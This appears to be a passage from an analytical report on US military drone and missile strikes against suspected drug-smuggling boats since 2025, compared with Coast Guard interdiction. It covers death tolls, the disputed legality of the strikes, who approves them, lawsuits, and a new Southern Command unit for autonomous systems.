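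The Coast Guard could also test a directive without arming a drone. Drones already follow the boats that HITRON's helicopter crews stop. Software on the drones could record each moment when the directive would have allowed a shot, and analysts could compare those records with what the crew did. The most useful cases would be those in which the software would have fired but the crew did not. But HITRON stops only dozens of boats in a typical year, so a rare error, such as mistaking a fishing boat with a net over its bow for a go-fast, might not show up for a long time.

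## Military strikes on suspected smuggling boats since 2025

The Coast Guard keeps its drones unarmed, but the US military has used armed drones against the same kinds of boats. Since September 2025, the military has killed more than 240 people in strikes on vessels it suspects of carrying drugs. Aircrews usually fire missiles at the whole boat with people aboard, whereas a Coast Guard marksman would fire bullets at its engines. The Defense Department named the campaign Operation Southern Spear in November 2025.

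### Strikes and deaths

The latest strike killed six people in the Caribbean on November 30, 2026. It was the 73rd the government has disclosed, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). The article gives two counts of the total killed in the strikes by that date, at least 246 from the Associated Press and at least 249 from United Press International.

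Counts of the dead differ partly because reporters treat missing people differently. On May 31, *Death toll from US strikes on suspected drug boats passes 200* (Slayton, 2026) reported 62 strikes and 205 dead, including 17 people whom searchers found dead or did not find. On June 22, a Military Times tally in Navy Times' *A list of US military strikes against alleged drug-carrying vessels* (2025) listed 66 strikes but only 196 dead. The four June strikes killed eight people outright, so the two tallies agree exactly if Military Times left out those 17.

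Counts of strikes also differ because the highest seem to include Ecuadorian boats that US forces intercepted and then sank with nobody aboard. MarineLink's *Recent Changes in U.S. At-Sea Interdiction of Illicit Narcotics* mentions totals as high as 78 by September 19, 2026. Southern Command, which runs US military operations in Latin America and the Caribbean, put the number of these Ecuadorian boats at eight or more, according to LBC's *Trump administration sued by Ecuadorian fisherman over alleged drone strike*. Subtracting eight from 78 leaves 70, and three strikes since then bring the total to 73.

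All these counts depend on what the military announces. Southern Command told inspectors it could not release a full list, according to the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026), a quarterly report to Congress.

The number of strikes carried out by drones is not public. In November 2025, after 19 strikes, sources told CNN, in a story carried by the California station KION, that most had involved MQ-9 Reaper drones and the others crewed gunships and fighter jets. The Maritime Executive's *One Killed in U.S. Attack on Suspected Drug Smuggling Boat* reported that the first 28 strikes appeared to involve small guided missiles, but that video of the 29th seemed to show cannon fire, probably from a crewed AC-130J gunship. The New York Times' *Military Quietly Accelerates Boat Strikes, Deploying More Aircraft* reported that the military later added more armed Reapers and more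 secret attack airplanes. Drones probably carried out most of the early strikes, but the available evidence is too weak to estimate their share since then.

### What the government has published

Southern Command usually releases a few sentences and a short video after a strike. U.S. Southern Command's *Lethal Kinetic Strike, September 9, 2026* (2026), a three-sentence statement, reports that a go-fast boat was on a known smuggling route in the Caribbean and that the strike killed three "narco-terrorists." It includes only one sentence of evidence: "Confirmed intelligence revealed the vessel's active involvement in narco-trafficking." Southern Command repeated that sentence word for word after the strike on November 30.

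After the second strike, in September 2025, President Trump told reporters that bags of cocaine and fentanyl had spattered all over the ocean and that the government had recordings, according to Democracy Now!'s *Alejandro Was Murdered* (2025). The video released at the time shows a small boat exploding. The family of Alejandro Carranza Medina, a Colombian, believes he died in that strike while fishing for tuna and marlin.

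The best physical evidence came from the Dominican navy, which recovered 377 packages containing about 1,000 kilograms of cocaine after a strike on September 19, 2025. This supports the military's claim about one boat, but it is little evidence for a campaign of 73 strikes.

Smuggling by sea has fallen by 65 percent in the western Caribbean and 60 percent in the eastern Caribbean, according to an official in Seapower's *Officials Provide Update on Operation Southern Spear 1 Year After its Launch* (2026). But Drug Enforcement Administration analysts found no effect on the supply or price of cocaine in the United States, according to MarineLink's account of a July 2026 Washington Post story about internal reviews. Both claims could be true, because the analysts also found that traffickers had switched to other routes and to aircraft.

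### A strike and an interdiction compared

The Coast Guard and the military have worked in the same waters throughout the campaign. The Lead Inspector General reports that from April to June 2026, the Coast Guard made 25 drug interdictions, seized nearly 21 tons of cocaine and detained 45 people. In the same three months, the military struck at least 19 boats and killed about 56 people.

| Step | Coast Guard interdiction | Military strike |
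|---|---|---|
| Order to stop | By radio, loudspeaker and lights | None that the military has described |
| Warning | Warning shots, unless they would endanger someone | None that the military has described |
| Target | The engines | The boat and the people in it |
| Survivors | The crew rescues and detains them | The military usually asks a coast guard to search |
| Evidence | The boarding team seizes the cargo | The explosion destroys most of it |
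| Trial | Prosecutors in the United States or another country can bring charges | None in the United States so far |

Mark Cancian and Chris Park of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called the method of the first strike unprecedented because a missile sank the boat "without warning and with the crew onboard," according to Air Force Times' *Ocean isn't free-fire zone for US military drug interdiction*. They predicted that forces that shot first would eventually make a mistake.

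People who survive a missile strike have little chance of rescue. The US Coast Guard searched after ten strikes between October 2025 and June 2026. It recovered a survivor and two bodies in one search and found nobody in the other nine. A drone can circle above survivors for hours but can't pick them up. By contrast, when HITRON disables a boat, the helicopter crew is already overhead and a cutter is usually on its way.

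On December 30, 2025, the military attacked three boats traveling together. After a missile hit the first, the people in the other two jumped overboard and swam away before follow-up strikes destroyed their boats. The aircrews had waited for them to leave, which is more restraint than in September. Southern Command then notified the Coast Guard, according to The Maritime Executive's *Search Launched for Four Survivors After U.S. Strike on Three Drug Boats*. The Coast Guard called off its search on January 2 without finding anyone.

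Suspects who survive a strike are hard to put on trial. In October 2025, the Navy picked up two survivors of a strike and sent them home to Ecuador and Colombia within days. Both went free. In the Ecuadorian's case, prosecutors had no evidence that he had committed a crime in Ecuador. A Coast Guard boarding team would have had the cargo as evidence.

Boarding also reveals mistakes, and when the Coast Guard stops an innocent boat, the people aboard can go home. *The Coast Guard Seizes. The Military Kills. Why?* (The Steady State and Eiland, 2026) cites a Coast Guard report that 27 percent of its interdiction operations in 2024 did not lead to any "drug disruption." Some of those crews may have thrown their cargo into the sea, and the military may choose its targets more carefully, so the figure is not an error rate.

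The Coast Guard seized a record amount of cocaine in fiscal 2025, which overlapped with the strikes by only a month. It has seized more than 260,000 pounds in a Pacific operation that began in August 2025, according to MarineLink. But its overall drug seizures fell 36 percent in the first half of fiscal 2026 from a year earlier. It also had fewer ships available, with about two cutters a day in the area in spring 2026, down from five in August and September 2025.

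The military can also destroy boats without killing their crews. Between late August and mid-September 2026, US forces removed the crews of Ecuadorian boats they said were resupplying smugglers, and handed the crews to Ecuador before sinking the boats. Southern Command has since returned to lethal strikes.

### The claim of armed conflict

The government defends the strikes as acts of war. In early October 2025, Trump notified Congress that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" (a war against groups rather than a country) with drug cartels, and that smugglers were "unlawful combatants." In such a war, the peacetime limits on police use of force would not apply, and soldiers could attack enemy fighters without warning.

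The administration has two supporting arguments. According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Strikes Suspected Drug Boat in Eastern Pacific, Killing Six* (2026), it treats cocaine imports as a form of violence, which would make the strikes collective self-defense. Officials told reporters that listing cartels as foreign terrorist organizations lets the military treat them like any other terrorist group. The second argument is weak because the law behind that list deals with money, immigration and criminal support for the groups, and does not authorize the use of force.

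Critics answer that there is no war. International courts look for an organized armed group and intense, sustained fighting, and selling drugs does not count as fighting, even if the drugs kill many people. Good Morning America reported that the Trinidadian families suing in Boston make this argument and conclude that human rights law governs the strikes. Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026) reports that Ben Saul, a UN special rapporteur, counted 68 strikes and at least 223 deaths up to August 2026 and found the strikes unlawful and plausibly crimes against humanity. The critics include John Yoo, who defended very broad presidential war powers as a Justice Department lawyer under George W. Bush.

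The critics' case is stronger, since the government has not described any attack by these boats. Even in a real war, the military could target only members of enemy forces and civilians taking part in the fighting. General Francis Donovan, the head of Southern Command, told Congress in March 2026 that the military considers both what a boat is doing and whether the people aboard belong to a listed group. The full list is secret, so outsiders can't check this. Associated Press interviews in Venezuela suggested that some of the dead had been running drugs but were laborers and fishermen, not cartel leaders.

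Using drones helped the government argue that the strikes could continue without congressional approval. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. As that deadline approached, the Justice Department told lawmakers that the deadline did not apply because the strikes relied largely on unmanned aircraft and put no American forces in danger. The government therefore considers the campaign enough of a war to justify killing people, but does not consider it "hostilities" that require a vote. Its argument would be harder to make if the strikes relied on helicopters whose crews smugglers could shoot at.

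### The second strike of September 2, 2025

The first strike of the campaign hit a boat from Venezuela with 11 people aboard. Officials confirmed in CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea* that the military used an aircraft painted like a civilian plane. Nine died immediately. A source told CBS News that a second strike killed the other two as they tried to climb back onto the wreck.

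The public did not learn of this until late November. Jim Himes, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, watched the video and described "two individuals in clear distress, without any means of locomotion," according to IBTimes UK's *ACLU Sues Pentagon, Says Caribbean Drug-Boat Strikes Violated US and International Law*. The law of war forbids attacks on shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting. The Defense Department's manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order.

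The two men had no working boat, and nobody has claimed that they were shooting. The department and several Republicans in Congress replied that the men might still have been "in the fight," which makes sense only if salvaging cocaine or calling for another boat counts as fighting.

Accounts of who ordered the second strike differ:

- The Washington Post's sources said that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given a spoken order beforehand to kill everyone aboard. A Pentagon spokesperson called the story completely false.
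- Officials told The New York Times that Hegseth had ordered a lethal strike but had given no instructions about survivors, and had not ordered the second strike after seeing them.
- The White House said that Hegseth had authorized Admiral Frank Bradley to conduct the strikes and that Bradley had acted within the law.
- Bradley, who directed the operation, told lawmakers that there had been no order to leave no survivors.

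In all of these accounts, people made the decisions, and Bradley was in charge when the survivors were in view. The accounts differ on how much choice Hegseth had left him. An order to kill everyone would have made Hegseth almost as directly responsible for the second strike as Bradley. If Hegseth only cleared an attack on the boat, his role was closer to that of an admiral who issues a statement of no objection, and the decision about the two men was Bradley's. Hegseth could still face questions under command responsibility about what he did when he learned of the second strike.

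Neither man has faced any public punishment. Bradley took over US Special Operations Command a month after the strike, before the public knew about the survivors. The Washington Post reported that the military then changed its procedures to provide for rescuing survivors.

### Who approves the strikes now

The military's announcements have become vaguer about who orders the strikes. In December 2025 the Pentagon's press secretary said that the president and Hegseth were directing them, and Southern Command's statement about the three boats attacked on December 30 named Hegseth. By May 2026 its statements named General Donovan instead. *SOUTHCOM Conducts First Drug Boat Strike Under New Task Force* (South, 2026) reported that a new counter-cartel task force carried out its first strike in August. The statements in September and November named only that task force and Southern Command.

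The change may be only in the wording. But if approval has moved down from the president to a general or the general's staff, authority has been delegated as it was for the Coast Guard's disabling fire, with much more at stake. A coxswain's shot into an engine usually leaves witnesses who can describe what happened, while a military strike may leave none.

Donovan's predecessor, Admiral Alvin Holsey, retired in December 2025 after only about a year in the job. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that Holsey had been concerned about the legal basis for the strikes. If they were right, he was the most senior officer known to have had doubts about the strikes, which continued after he left.

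### The Justice Department's opinion

People who carry out the strikes rely on a secret opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice binds the executive branch. Newspapers reported in November 2025 that the opinion accepts that there is an armed conflict and concludes that people who take part in the strikes should not face prosecution if they follow the laws of war. The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights sued to obtain the opinion, but its text does not appear to be public.

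The protection in the secret opinion differs from section 526 and from the immunity for shooting down drug planes. Congress published the conditions for both of those, while the opinion's conditions are known only from leaks. The department that wrote the opinion also decides whether to prosecute.

An opinion can't bind a court, and a later administration could withdraw it, but it would probably protect most of those involved. In 2009 the Justice Department decided not to prosecute CIA interrogators who had stayed within its earlier legal advice, even though it had by then rejected that advice. The second strike is a harder case because the immunity reportedly depends on the laws of war, and killing shipwrecked men may have broken them. The opinion also gives no protection abroad. The Steady State and Eiland argue that everyone involved, from Donovan to the drone operator who fires, could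 be at legal risk when traveling to other countries.

The Pentagon's press secretary said that "the best military and civilian lawyers up and down the chain of command" approved the strikes (The Western Journal, *Pentagon Sends Coast Guard to Rescue 2 Survivors After Latest Deadly Strike*, 2026). Hegseth had dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force months before the first strike, so the others may have felt less free to object.

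### Inquiries, Congress and the courts

In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general began evaluating the boat strikes, without a request from Congress. The evaluation covers six stages of each attack, from the commander's intent and the choice of target to the decision, the strike and the assessment afterward, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon inspector general to review US strikes on suspected drug boats*. The results do not appear to be public yet. They could show whether commanders skipped steps, as investigators found in Peru, but a strike that followed every step could still be unlawful if there is no war.

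Congress has done little to restrain the campaign. In October 2025 the Senate rejected, by 51 to 48, a resolution that would have barred strikes that Congress had not approved. In January 2026 Vice President JD Vance broke a tie to defeat another war powers measure, according to Straight Arrow News' *Families of Trinidadian men killed in boat strike sue US government*. Lawmakers did withhold a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until they received unedited video of the strikes. An attempt to impeach him failed. The Democrats' gains in the November 2026 elections make closer scrutiny likely from January 2027.

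Neither of the two lawsuits over the attacks has produced a ruling on whether the strikes are legal. The Trinidadian families are suing for wrongful death and, according to The Intercept (2026), for extrajudicial killing under the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue over serious violations of international law. They say the two men threatened nobody and the military could have used less than lethal force, according to OPB's *Families of killed men file first U.S. federal lawsuit* (2026). A court would apply a similar test to a police shooting. The government will probably argue that courts should not review a war.

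Ecuadorian fishermen filed the second suit, over the March 2026 attack that the Defense Department denies. Ecuadorian authorities had inspected the boat for three hours that day and cleared it, according to the complaint as reported in WLRN's *Fishermen from Ecuador sue Trump administration over boat strike* (2026). Rios's *Ecuadorian fishermen sue US over mysterious boat strike* reports that the weapons were small drones carrying explosives. The men say that armed English speakers, some in vests marked "US Coast Guard," then detained them, according to IBTimes UK's *Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue US for $5 Million Over Alleged Drone Strike* (2026). The Coast Guard has denied involvement in such incidents. The Washington Post reported in August that the attack was part of a CIA program. If so, someone presumably approved it, but the fishermen have no way to find out who.

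### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In April 2026 Donovan ordered a new unit, the Southern Command Autonomous Warfare Command, to use autonomous, semi-autonomous and unmanned systems against cartels and other threats, and to help after natural disasters. Military Times reported that the announcement gave no start date for the unit. By August the unit's tasks included watching the sea with flying and floating drones, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Southern Command Completes 68th Lethal Drug Boat Strike*. The Navy had likewise described an earlier group of robotic vessels and aircraft, under the name Southern Spear, as tools for detecting and monitoring smugglers.

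There is no public evidence that any of the new command's systems is armed or has taken part in a strike. This is only moderately reassuring, because the command's mission is broad enough to include weapons and the Pentagon does not say which aircraft carry out the strikes.

The drones known to have fired are Reapers, which crews pilot remotely under the direction of senior officers. A law requiring human approval for every shot would therefore not have prevented any of the known Reaper strikes. The dispute is about the rules the crews and officers followed, which let them kill suspected smugglers without warning, even when the suspects posed no immediate threat. Under police rules, the crews could have tracked the boats until a cutter arrived.

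Autonomy could still matter earlier, when someone decides which boats are suspicious. Southern Command's recent statements mention a go-fast boat on a known smuggling route. Software can recognize both the type of boat and the route, but fishermen also use fast boats on those routes. The inspector general is separately examining how well Southern Command and its contractors turn surveillance into intelligence, which could reveal how much of that work software already does.
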